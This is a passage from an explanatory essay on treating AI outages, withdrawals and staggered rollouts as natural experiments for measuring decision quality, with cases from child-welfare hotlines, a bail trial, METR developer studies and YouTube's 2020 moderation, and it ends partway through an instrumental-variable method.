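# AI outages as natural experiments on the quality of decisions

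## Outages, withdrawals and rollouts as natural experiments

When an AI system used at work goes down or its operator withdraws it, people go on making the same kind of decision without it. One way to find out what the system contributed is to compare decisions from before and after the loss, or from places that lost the system and places that kept it.

In Oregon, for example, workers on the state's child protection hotline take reports of abuse and neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate the family. From 2018, an algorithm used the state's child welfare records to give them a score for the risk that a child would later end up in foster care or under investigation. Ho and Burke (2022) reported in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that the state told staff in May 2022 that they would stop using the score at the end of June. After that date, workers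 still make the same decisions about incoming calls, but without the score.

Researchers may be able to use such a switch to answer three questions. The first is whether decisions get better or worse: whether workers now pass over more children who later come to harm, or investigate more families who didn't need it. The second is whether some groups are treated differently than before. Oregon said it dropped the score to reduce disparities, so researchers there would check whether investigations are now spread more evenly across racial groups. The third is whether people have become dependent on the system, meaning that they perform worse after losing it than they would if they had never had it. A score may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It could reduce errors overall and still widen a racial gap, and people probably come to depend more on a score that is very useful.

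### What counts as a natural experiment

A natural experiment compares groups that were formed, as if at random, by events outside the researcher's control. In a randomised trial, something like a coin toss decides who gets the tool, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. In a natural experiment, an outside event decides this instead, and that event must be unrelated to the cases themselves.

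That condition can easily fail. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the tool that inspired Oregon's, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In their data, 92.5% of the reports to the hotline came with a score. The other 7.5% are a poor comparison group because the county showed no score when it had too little information about the family, and families with few records differ from those with many. Scores missing because of a server crash would have been much more informative, since a crash doesn't depend on how much the county knows about a family.

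Such a crash is an outage, an unplanned period in which a system gives no usable output. A withdrawal is a deliberate end to the use of a system, temporary or permanent, as in Oregon. In a staggered rollout, different groups get a system on different dates, so the groups still waiting show what happens without it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used this kind of rollout to study 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes in work at firms that had adopted the tools with changes elsewhere over the same months.

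The fallback is whatever makes the decision when the system is unavailable. It can be a person, a simple rule, another AI or nobody, and a comparison means little unless we know which. Oregon's switch is a poor natural experiment for two reasons. First, the fallback was another screening procedure, the Structured Decision Making model, which many other child welfare agencies already used. A before-and-after study would therefore compare two procedures and reveal little about how hotline workers judge unaided. Second, the state switched all its hotline workers on the same date, so no group kept the old score to show what would have happened without the change.

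The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of event. Decision quality here means how well decisions serve a stated goal, measured by errors or later outcomes. Speed and volume alone do not measure it. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, both coding assistants and the more autonomous coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not carry through fully to the software the firms produced. With agents, reviews of new code took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Counting only lines of code or finished updates would have missed these problems.

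### Systems that decide and systems that advise

Some AI systems make decisions without human review, such as fraud filters that block card payments. When a fraud filter goes down, either a person or a cruder rule checks the payments, or they all go through. An outage of such a system comes close to the comparison most people imagine between machine and human decisions.

Most of the evidence concerns systems that only advise. Allegheny's hotline workers see a score from 1 to 20, along with what the caller told them, and have access to hundreds of items of data on the people involved. Cases at the top of the scale get a label that makes investigation the default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one. Staff can still override the label. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that their decisions agreed with it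 in 61% of labelled cases over two years.

Taking away an advisory tool allows a comparison between people who have advice and people who don't. How much this shows about the tool depends on how people had been using the advice. If they had been ignoring it, their decisions won't change, and the outage will look harmless even if the tool was more accurate than they were. If they had been copying it, the outage comes close to a direct comparison of the tool's decisions with their own. Finding no difference could equally mean that the tool was useless or that people ignored it, so a good study also records how often people followed the advice while they had it.

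People can also have good reasons to depart from a score. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home or whether someone will call the hotline about the child again. A worker deciding whether to investigate also has to consider things such as whether there was a recent investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers may trust the score as a measure of risk without acting on it every time.

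### Why accuracy on a test set does not settle the matter

Developers usually evaluate a system on a test set, a collection of past cases with known outcomes, and report how often its predictions were right. A good result on this test does not show that the system improves its users' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts, separate three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how its output affects a judge's decisions. A tool that predicts fairly well may still do worse than the judge, who can see information that is not in the database, and even a tool that predicts better than the judge may change nothing if the judge disregards it.

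High accuracy can also be misleading. In an example from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, fewer than 5% of arrested people go on to reoffend, so a model that never predicts a new offence is right more than 95% of the time but useless for identifying who will reoffend.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether risk predictions improved a judge's decisions to release people on a signature after an arrest or demand cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the experiment, in which the judge received a risk assessment and a recommendation for a random subset of hearings. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge could not see it and about 75.5% when the judge could, but the judge's error rate did not change. Replacing the judge with the recommendation would have led to more mistakes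 on two of the three outcomes it predicts, missed court dates and new violent crimes, because it tended to demand bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

The judge's error rate is itself hard to measure. A court learns how people behave after release only for those it releases, so it can't observe the mistake of detaining someone who would have behaved well. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are observable only for cases that were decided a certain way. Test sets have the same problem, because their "known outcomes" come from the same past decisions.

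Court records show when a judge releases someone who then offends, but not when a judge demands bail from someone who would have behaved if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this gap by comparing hearings with and without a recommendation. The share of needless bail decisions equals the share of all arrested people who would have behaved if released, minus the share whom the judge released and who did behave. The first share is unknown, but because the trial assigned recommendations at random, it is the same on average in both groups and cancels out when one group's rate of needless bail is subtracted from the other's. The trial therefore measures how recommendations change the rate of needless bail, but not the rate itself. An outage can support the same comparison if the cases that arrive while the system is down resemble the rest.

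Test sets and many trials also leave out how people change as they use a tool. They may trust it more each week, or get tired of its alerts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They add that a trial may find no effect simply because the tool delivers its help badly, since an alert can affect a patient's outcome only through what the doctor does after seeing it.

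### Why randomised trials are getting harder

When researchers can randomly assign access to an AI tool by person or by task, comparing results with and without it is usually better than waiting for an outage. Such experiments are harder to run now that people have become reluctant to be in the group without AI.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer). METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from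 15% less to 9% more).

In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why METR does not trust these newer numbers. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR (2026) that they had left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI if the coin toss required it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

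Holding tasks back from a trial can lower its estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time for six of them by 10% and for the other four by 60%. The average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks with the larger saving, the estimate falls to 22.5%, and if the developer holds back all four, it falls to 10%. Careful randomisation of the remaining tasks cannot correct this, because the missing tasks were never randomised. The estimate will also be too low if the developers who refuse to take part are the ones who gain most from AI.

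Problems also arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, so "time spent on the task" was no longer a meaningful measure. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must explain some of the refusals, though METR attributes most of them to what developers now expect from AI. METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, by an unknown amount, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable". *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and puts the speedup for the whole sample at 6%, with figures from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its estimates are deliberately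 on the high side, to show how much selection might have lowered the measured speedup. These findings apply to the tools of late 2025.

Asking people what they gain is cheaper than running a trial, but in METR's first trial developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said they would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR calls this weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model estimate the salaries. Still, it expects that trials may become more expensive as work without AI takes more extra effort, and it suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for the month.

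Even people who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned AI use in the control group among the main threats to such trials. In the experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 13% of the control group probably used AI, though they were supposed to work unaided. The researchers had direct evidence for 6%, and inferred AI use by the other 7% from sudden jumps in word count after people left the experiment's page. Hidden use makes the two groups more alike, so a helpful tool looks less helpful than it is.

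An outage removes the tool from all its users at once, including developers who would have turned down METR's $50 an hour. It also interrupts tasks that would never have made the study's list, such as one that takes twenty hours. But no one controls what the developers do next. Some will wait, some will write the code by hand, and some will switch to a rival company's model.

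## What is compared when people take over

A developer who loses an AI assistant for an afternoon is in a different position from one who has never used it. The developer in the outage may be out of practice at writing code by hand, or may have agreed to a deadline that only made sense with the assistant. To interpret what happens during an outage, we need to keep four states apart:

- people who have never had the system
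- people who are using it
- people who have just lost it
- the system deciding alone

An outage lets researchers compare people who have just lost the system with people who are using it. That comparison suits a manager who wants to predict how the next outage will affect decisions. A manager deciding whether to adopt the system needs to compare people using it with people who never had it. A manager deciding whether to automate fully needs to know how well the system does alone, and an outage gives no direct evidence of that because the system makes no decisions while it is down.

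Studies often treat people who have just lost a system as if they had never had it. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare a human alone, a human with AI, and AI alone, but in their Dane County trial the same judge handled hearings both with and without the AI risk assessment. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), reports that court staff gave the judge the assessment only when the case number ended in an even digit. The "human alone" was therefore a judge who had seen the assessment in about half of the other cases.

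Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that what a judge saw in earlier cases does not affect the decision in the current one. That is plausible for a printed sheet that the judge receives in every other case, but less plausible for developers who have written code with AI for a year or two. When such developers did tasks without AI in METR's later trial, the results probably reflected some of their dependence on AI as well as the tool's benefit.

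### How the outage effect divides

Let N be the error rate of people who never had the system, U the error rate of people using it, and L the error rate of people who have just lost it. The benefit of adoption is N − U, dependence is L − N, and the outage effect is L − U. It follows that

L − U = (N − U) + (L − N)

or, in words, outage effect = benefit of adoption + dependence.

Suppose an office checks insurance claims. Its staff would get 20% of claims wrong if they had never had an AI tool, but they get 12% wrong while using it and 25% wrong when it goes down. The benefit of adoption is 8 percentage points, dependence is 5, and the outage effect is 13. If the office treated the outage effect as the benefit of adoption, it would overstate that benefit by more than half.

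Dependence of this size doesn't necessarily justify giving up the tool. If the tool is down 2% of the time, the office's average error rate is about 12.3%, still far below the 20% it would have had if it had never adopted the tool. The tool would have to be down more than 61% of the time for the average to exceed 20%. This assumes that a mistake does the same harm whenever it happens, which is doubtful in a hospital, where an outage may also cut off the lab results that would have caught the mistake.

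People can also learn from a tool. Suppose that staff have picked up some of its patterns and get only 17% of claims wrong when it goes down. The outage effect is then 5 points, the benefit of adoption is still 8, and dependence is −3. If staff had learned enough to do just as well without the tool, the outage effect would be zero, and the tool would look useless even though it had cut the error rate by 8 points.

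An office can't work out from the outage effect alone how much it gained by adopting the tool. An effect of 13 points could be a benefit of 8 and dependence of 5, or a benefit of 3 and dependence of 10. To separate them, researchers need an estimate of N, the error rate of people who never had the tool. Records from before adoption provide one, but the claims may have become harder since then. Offices still waiting for the tool in a staggered rollout provide a better one if their claims and staff are similar. Newly hired staff are less useful than they seem, because they trained in an office organised around the tool. Experimenters can create all three conditions by giving some people AI, taking it away from some of them, and never giving it to others.

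### How dependence changes during an outage

People may do worse after losing a system for several reasons, and these change at different speeds.

The effects of surprise should fade fastest. In the first hour, people may not know whether the system is down or just slow, so they retry, look for instructions, and perhaps act on an old score still on the screen. Most of this should stop once they know what has happened and what the fallback is, probably within a day or so. Surprise may have almost no effect in an outage that the operator announced in advance.

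Information lost in an outage stays unavailable until someone restores it. An office may have stopped keeping a paper list or paying for a database because the AI system made it redundant, and its staff then know less than staff who never had the system. Only this kind of loss counts as dependence. If the system supplied facts that nobody had before, losing them returns people to where they would have been without it, and the loss reflects part of the benefit of adoption.

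During an outage, people can often still find the information the AI used, but they need more time. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a trial in which child protection teams could consult a risk score for randomly chosen families. The score came from child welfare records that the teams could already open. If the tool failed, they would lose a summary and have to read more of the history themselves.

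The extra workload can grow as an outage goes on, especially if the office cut staff after adopting the system. If 100 claims arrive each day and the remaining staff can check 80 by hand, the backlog is 20 claims after one day and 200 after ten. Staff may then rush and make more errors, even though their skill hasn't changed. The pressure eases when the office brings in more people or turns work away.

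Deskilling, a lasting loss of unaided skill, is present from the start of an outage. It should shrink slowly, and only as people practise, which may take weeks or months. If the experienced staff have retired, the skill may not return without new training.

The way errors change during an outage can give a clue to their causes. A jump in errors that fades within hours suggests surprise, while a steady rise over several days suggests workload. An outage effect that stays constant is harder to interpret, because lost information, deskilling and the loss of the tool's ordinary benefit could all produce it. In a very long outage, people may regain most of the skill they had lost and forget what the tool taught them. The outage effect then approaches the benefit of adopting the tool, but by then the cases may have changed too.

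### Selective labels

All these calculations need error rates, and selective labels hide some of the errors. On a child protection hotline, workers "screen in" a call when they send someone to investigate and "screen out" the rest. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied 83,311 reports to the Allegheny County hotline from 2010 to 2014. For screened-in calls, the researchers could see whether the child entered foster care within two years, but they treated the outcomes of screened-out calls as unknown because nobody had investigated.

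Here is an invented example, with 1,000 similar calls while a risk score is working and 1,000 while it is down:

| | Screened in, child later enters foster care | Screened in, child does not | Screened out, outcome unknown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score working | 60 | 340 | 600 |
| Score down | 65 | 435 | 500 |

Workers found five more children who went into foster care when the score was down than when it was working, even though the share of investigations that led to foster care was 13% rather than 15%. The lower share alone would suggest that the workers chose worse. As in the bail trial, if the two sets of calls are alike, the unknown total number of such children cancels out of the comparison. Finding five more therefore means that five fewer were among the screened-out calls, whether that number fell from 10 to 5 or from 200 to 195.

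The workers also made 95 more investigations that did not lead to foster care, or 19 for each extra child found. Whether their decisions got better depends on how the agency weighs a missed child against a needless investigation. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recommends stating such weights openly, because the two kinds of mistake often harm different people. In lending, for example, the lender loses money on a bad loan, while the applicant is harmed by a mistaken refusal.

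This calculation fails if the outage affects the outcome other than through the screening decision. Officials and courts decide which children enter foster care. If investigators also normally see the score, an outage could change how often they recommend removing a child from home, even among identical families. Researchers can reduce this problem by using an outcome measured outside the agency. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. These records omit harm that never leads to a hospital visit, but that is true for both screened-in and screened-out children.

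An outage can reveal outcomes that are normally hidden if the fallback is to let everything through. When a fraud filter is down and a bank approves every card payment, the bank later finds out which of those payments were fraudulent. It can then run the filter on the same payments and count how many good ones the filter would have blocked. If the bank blocks every payment during the outage, it can't find out which ones would have been fraudulent.

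Selective labels also affect the system itself, since developers train it on the same incomplete records. A model trained only on screened-in calls learns how likely foster care is for families that a worker already thought worth investigating, so its predictions for families that workers nearly always screen out are guesses. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling this gap with the workers' judgement, by treating the child as not needing placement when a call has less than a 5% chance of being screened in. In the real Allegheny data, this made little difference to measured performance. In a partly artificial version, the model trained only on known outcomes did badly on cases the workers would confidently and correctly have screened out, and the usual test on known outcomes did not reveal the problem. The remedy depends on workers being right when they agree, because the model will also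 learn any prejudice they share.

### Measuring a change in disparity

To see whether a system changes the difference between two groups, researchers measure the gap with and without the system, and subtract. In Imai and colleagues' preliminary data, the judge released 79.1% of women and 73.6% of men on a signature without the assessment, a gap of 5.5 points. With the assessment, the judge released 83.8% of women and 71.8% of men, a gap of 12 points. The assessment seems to have widened the gap by about 6.5 points. But each half of the trial included only about 200 women, so chance could easily produce a change of this size, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

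The outage identity also applies to gaps between groups. If a gap widens when a tool goes down, the tool may have been keeping it smaller. Or the gap may have widened because staff had come to depend on the tool, for example if its loss overloaded them and left less time for families whose situation takes longer to understand.

A gap in decisions also says little about how many of them were wrong. In the next invented example, each group has 100 families, and we know which of them need an investigation:

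| | Need investigation | Investigated | Missed | Needless | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A, score working | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Group B, score working | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Group A, score down | 40 | 30 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Group B, score down | 20 | 30 | 8 | 18 | 26 |

When the score is unavailable, workers investigate 30 families in each group, and the 20-point gap in investigations disappears, as does the gap in error rates. But total errors rise from 12 to 52, because the workers now do badly for both groups. Their errors are mostly missed children in group A and needless investigations in group B, so the groups are treated differently even though their error rates are equal. A study of disparity should report missed cases and needless interventions separately for each group.

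In practice, nobody has the data in the first column of this table. Records of "need" may also be biased, for instance if teachers and police report one group more readily than the other. Group A's higher figure could then reflect closer surveillance, in which case equal investigation rates might be an improvement after all.

Selective labels limit what researchers can measure here too. The bail trial gives only changes in needless bail, not its level, so researchers could tell that a recommendation widened the gap between women and men by three points, but not whether the gap started at zero or twenty points.

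Imai and colleagues use a stricter standard, principal fairness, which compares people whom the decision would affect in the same way. Some people would offend only if the judge released them, some would offend either way, and some would not offend either way. A judge meets this standard by treating men and women of the same type alike. Researchers cannot observe a person's type, so they have to estimate it, which requires stronger assumptions than comparing error rates does.

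### How the system would do alone

Few agencies would let an algorithm make such decisions unsupervised for an experiment. Grimon and Mills say that letting the algorithm alone decide for a group of families was legally and practically infeasible, so they had to estimate its results. But as D'Amour points out, researchers can run an algorithm on old cases to see what it would have recommended, whereas a judge cannot decide an old case again without knowing what the judge knows now. Researchers can then check the algorithm's recommendations for mistakes in cases where the human's decision revealed the outcome.

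In 943 hearings of the Dane County trial, the judge did not see the algorithm's recommendation. Each decision is judged here only by whether the person would commit a new violent crime if released on a signature. The judge released 195 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and required bail from 89 for whom it recommended release. The judge and the algorithm agreed on everyone else, so only these 284 cases can show a difference between their decisions.

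Of the 705 people the judge released, 36 committed a new violent crime. The assumption most favourable to the algorithm is that all 36 were among the 195. In that case, the judge was wrong about those 36 and the algorithm was wrong about the other 159. Nobody knows how the 89 would have behaved if released on a signature, but the most favourable assumption is that the algorithm was right about all of them. The judge would then have made 125 mistakes and the algorithm 159, so the algorithm would have done worse in these hearings even on those assumptions.

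That conclusion depends on weighing a needless demand for bail as heavily as a violent crime. If a violent crime counts as twice as bad, these worst-case numbers are no longer enough to reach a conclusion. The method gives a clear answer only when few enough outcomes are unknown or the known outcomes are lopsided enough. Researchers can get an exact figure by assuming that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, one of the conditions used in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). This is a strong assumption because judges and doctors usually see things that are not in the records.

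### YouTube without most of its reviewers

In 2020 YouTube came close to moderating videos with software alone. Its software normally looks for videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers, who decide whether to remove them. In an ordinary quarter the reviewers clear millions of videos the software had flagged, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic kept reviewers at home, YouTube could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, or let the software remove many videos without review. It chose the second, knowing that the software would take down some videos that broke no rules.

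YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, compared with 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, according to company figures reported by MyJoyOnline (2020), a Ghanaian news site. YouTube reinstated 25% of the appealed videos in the earlier quarter (about 41,000) and 50% in the later one (about 161,000). Reinstatements rose from about 0.7% to 1.4% of all removals.

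The rate of admitted mistakes doubled when most human checking stopped. The true rate of mistaken removals must have been higher, since uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals and the rest may never have been reviewed. This is another case of the selective labels problem. It would be wrong to apply the 50% to all removals, though, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. YouTube also mostly stopped giving "strikes", its formal penalties, for videos removed without human review. That probably gave people less reason to appeal, which would hide more mistakes.

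While fewer reviewers were working, YouTube also made its software stricter on violent extremism and child safety, accepting lower accuracy to catch more harmful videos. Removals in those areas more than tripled. Some of the extra mistakes therefore came from the stricter setting, and some of those would have happened even with all the reviewers present. Some reviewers were still working, and YouTube says only that "many" videos would go without human review.

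The comparison quarter was also unusual. The marketing research firm WARC noted that the quarter's 6.1 million removals were about two million below normal. Removals nearly doubled from that quarter, but the rise from a normal quarter was roughly 40%. People may also have uploaded different things during lockdown.

Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that software first detected 95% of the removed videos. This figure is easily mistaken for the share that software removed on its own. The share first flagged by software was already about 88% in the spring of 2018, when human review was still routine, according to figures in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* that the company later revised.

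Nobody can tell from these figures how many harmful videos stayed up in either quarter. YouTube expected to catch more of them by removing videos more broadly, and it may have been right, but appeals can't confirm this because an uploader whose harmful video stays up has no reason to appeal. The figures also describe the software of 2020, so they are a poor guide to how well today's systems would moderate alone.

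## When an outage is a fair test

As with YouTube's switch to software in 2020, other things may change at the same time as an outage and mislead researchers. Comparing an outage with ordinary working time is fair if four conditions hold:

- The timing of the outage has nothing to do with the cases people are deciding.
- Nothing else that affects the decisions fails at the same time.
- People do not move cases into or out of the outage, for instance by putting off the hard ones.
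- Researchers know what the fallback was.

### How often AI services fail

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published up to August 2024. For ChatGPT, Claude and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs (which let other software use their models), the median incident took about an hour to resolve, and the median gap between incidents was about two days. More than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours.

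Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a larger registry for January 2025 to October 2026. It contains 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, at 17 companies that make AI models. Anthropic had 303 of them and OpenAI 175. At least one company had a disruption in 2,215 of the 15,600 hours Wu studied, or 14%.

Researchers therefore have plenty of outages to study, but most are short. They show how people cope in the first hours after losing a system, but provide little evidence about whether lost skills come back.

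The companies' records are also a rough guide to who lost access and when. Of the 30 Claude outages that Chu and colleagues counted, 28 were partial, affecting a fairly small share of users. A study that treats all Claude users as cut off during a partial outage will underestimate the effect, because most of them still had access. Official starting times can also be late. On 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT reached an abnormal level about 25 minutes before OpenAI began investigating. In a one-hour outage, an error of that size would put nearly half the affected decisions in the wrong group.

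Some incidents are not outages, because the service keeps running. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that in 14.5% of the serious incidents in Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, the service gave poor answers or its content filters malfunctioned. People who keep using such a service get bad advice, which may be worse than none. These incidents are also easy to miss, because automatic monitors mainly check for slow or failed responses. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents at Microsoft, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services.

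### Failures that follow heavy demand

At OpenAI and Anthropic, incidents are much more common on weekdays than at weekends, and they peak between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Comparing outage hours with all other hours therefore means comparing busy working days with nights and weekends. Comparing them with the same hour on other days solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the service failed on a particular Tuesday because that Tuesday was unusual.

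Suppose a storm damages thousands of homes, and insurance staff across the country turn to the same AI tool, which fails under the load. The claims that day are harder than usual, so staff would have made more mistakes even with the tool working, and a comparison with normal days will overstate the effect of the outage.

It is hard to know how many outages begin this way, because 95% of companies' status reports give no cause. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, companies blamed too little capacity for 19%. Microsoft's engineers keep fuller notes. Chen and colleagues do not count overload as a separate cause, but they describe traffic surges that hit fixed limits in the settings. Engineers resolved 11.7% of the serious incidents by adding capacity or raising such limits.

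In some of the Microsoft cases, a single customer's requests overloaded the service, and engineers slowed those requests down. The outage is a bad test for that customer because its own unusual workload caused the failure. Other customers lost the service for a reason unconnected with their work, so the same outage could be a good test for them.

Heavy demand is only a problem if it is related to the cases in the study. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage that came as people were leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement to supply US defence networks. The rush of new users may have brought Claude down. But a boycott doesn't make insurance claims harder, so an insurer could still learn from that outage.

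Researchers can check whether the number of cases or the error rate was already rising in the hours before an outage. If so, something other than the outage was probably responsible for errors made during it. If both were steady, that explanation is less likely, but a sudden surge in cases could still have affected the service and the staff at the same moment.

### Other failures and postponed work

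Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a failure at a cloud company that the AI provider depended on. Such a failure can take down other services too. According to Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026*, a bug at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 brought down thousands of services that rely on it. An office that lost its AI tool that day may also have lost its document store or customer database, and those losses could have caused any extra mistakes.

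One remedy is to drop outages that overlap with a known cloud failure. Another is to check the work of staff in the same office who never use AI. If their work also got worse, losing the AI tool can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it if colleagues kept interrupting them for help.

People can also spoil the comparison by choosing what to work on. Suppose 70% of an office's claims are easy and 30% are hard, and staff working without AI get 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. If they work through everything during an outage, their error rate is 15.5%. If they leave the hard claims for the next day, it is 5%, below their usual 12% with the tool, so the outage would seem to have improved their work.

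In Wu's data, people who write trading bots for the Ethereum blockchain may have postponed work during AI outages. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new bot fell to 67% of its usual level. Over the next three days it was 82%, 66% and 123% of that level, with the final rise probably due to delayed work that was now ready. The number was about 15% below normal over the four days together, but measuring only the first day would have put the loss at a third. The rise is less certain than the drop, since the confidence interval for the 123% figure runs from 90% to 169%.

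The best protection against postponement is to sort cases by when they arrived, not by when staff decided them. A claim that arrived during the outage then counts as an outage case even if staff left it until the next morning. This measures the effect of the outage on all the cases that arrived during it, including those staff decided after the tool came back. Postponement is less of a worry where cases can't wait, as in an emergency department.

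### What people switch to

Someone who loses access to ChatGPT can open Claude instead. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reported a surge in searches for alternatives during a ChatGPT failure that lasted more than ten hours. People who switch lose a familiar tool but still have AI. If half the staff switch and work just as well, the average outage effect will be half as large as it would be without a substitute.

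People can also switch to smaller models that now run on ordinary devices without an internet connection, though these are not as good as the large cloud models (Notebookcheck, 2026). Researchers therefore need a record of what people used during the outage. The provider's logs can't supply it, because they show only that people stopped using that provider.

Switching works best if providers fail at different times. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers, but services from the same provider often failed together. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services in the study, while 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services. A user who switched from the Claude app to Anthropic's API would probably have found the API down too.

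Rival providers sometimes fail together. On 3 September 2026, users had trouble with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the same time, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages overlapped for 93 minutes.

Those 93 minutes are attractive to researchers because switching was much harder. But when several providers fail at once, it is more likely that something they share has failed, or that users leaving one service have overloaded the next. An outage that does well on the fourth condition may therefore be weak on the first or second. No company has linked the September failures to one another, and Grok's owner blamed an outage at its own computing centre in Memphis.

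### Comparing the same hours on earlier days

The simplest estimate takes the error rate during the outage and subtracts the average error rate at the same clock time on earlier days:

outage effect = errors during outage − average errors in the same hours on earlier days

If an outage runs from 10:00 to 12:00 on a Thursday, researchers could compare it with the same hours on the days just before it or on the previous three Thursdays. Nearby days are more likely to share the same staff and the same kind of cases. Previous Thursdays account for weekly patterns in the work, but more may have changed since then. Wu tries both, using the five days before the outage and the same weekday one, two and three weeks earlier.

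The earlier days must have no outages of their own, which is hard to satisfy when incidents come every few days. Wu excludes any comparison period that overlaps with another AI or cloud failure, and keeps an outage only if at least two clean periods remain. Of 404 outages at Anthropic and OpenAI, 198 met this requirement when the comparison periods were nearby days, and 98 when they were earlier weeks.

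A placebo test can show whether the comparison days were normal. Researchers repeat the calculation as if the outage had happened a day earlier, when the system was working, and should find no effect. Wu ran this test on liquidations, the forced sales of collateral when a loan on a blockchain becomes too risky. During outages, liquidations ran at 34% of their level on the comparison days. On the day before, they ran at 70%, with a confidence interval from 19% to 295%. Liquidations vary so much from day to day that chance could explain much of the drop during outages, and Wu treats the result as unresolved.

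### Difference-in-differences

Comparing with earlier days fails if something else changes on the day of the outage. A difference-in-differences estimate deals with this by subtracting the change in a group that did not lose the system:

outage effect = (A during − A before) − (B during − B before)

Suppose office A's error rate rises from 12% to 25% when its AI tool goes down. Office B has never used the tool, but its error rate rises from 18% to 21% on the same day because a storm has made claims harder everywhere. Subtracting office B's 3-point rise from office A's 13-point rise gives an estimate that losing the tool raised office A's error rate by 10 percentage points.

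The estimate is right only if office A's error rate would have risen by the same 3 points as office B's had the tool kept working. The two rates can start at different levels. Researchers can't check this condition directly, but they can see whether the two rates moved together in earlier weeks. The estimate will also be wrong if the outage affects office B. For instance, if B takes over some of A's claims, its staff may rush and make more mistakes, and subtracting B's increase will then understate the damage at A.

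### Using the outage as an instrumental variable

The first two methods give the average effect on all decisions, including those that nobody would have used AI for. This average is an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of having a system available whether or not people use it. To estimate the effect on the decisions that actually lost assistance, researchers can treat the outage as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the outcome only by changing the use of the system. They divide the change in errors by the change in use:

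effect per affected decision = (errors during outage − errors normally) / (share using AI normally − share using AI during outage)

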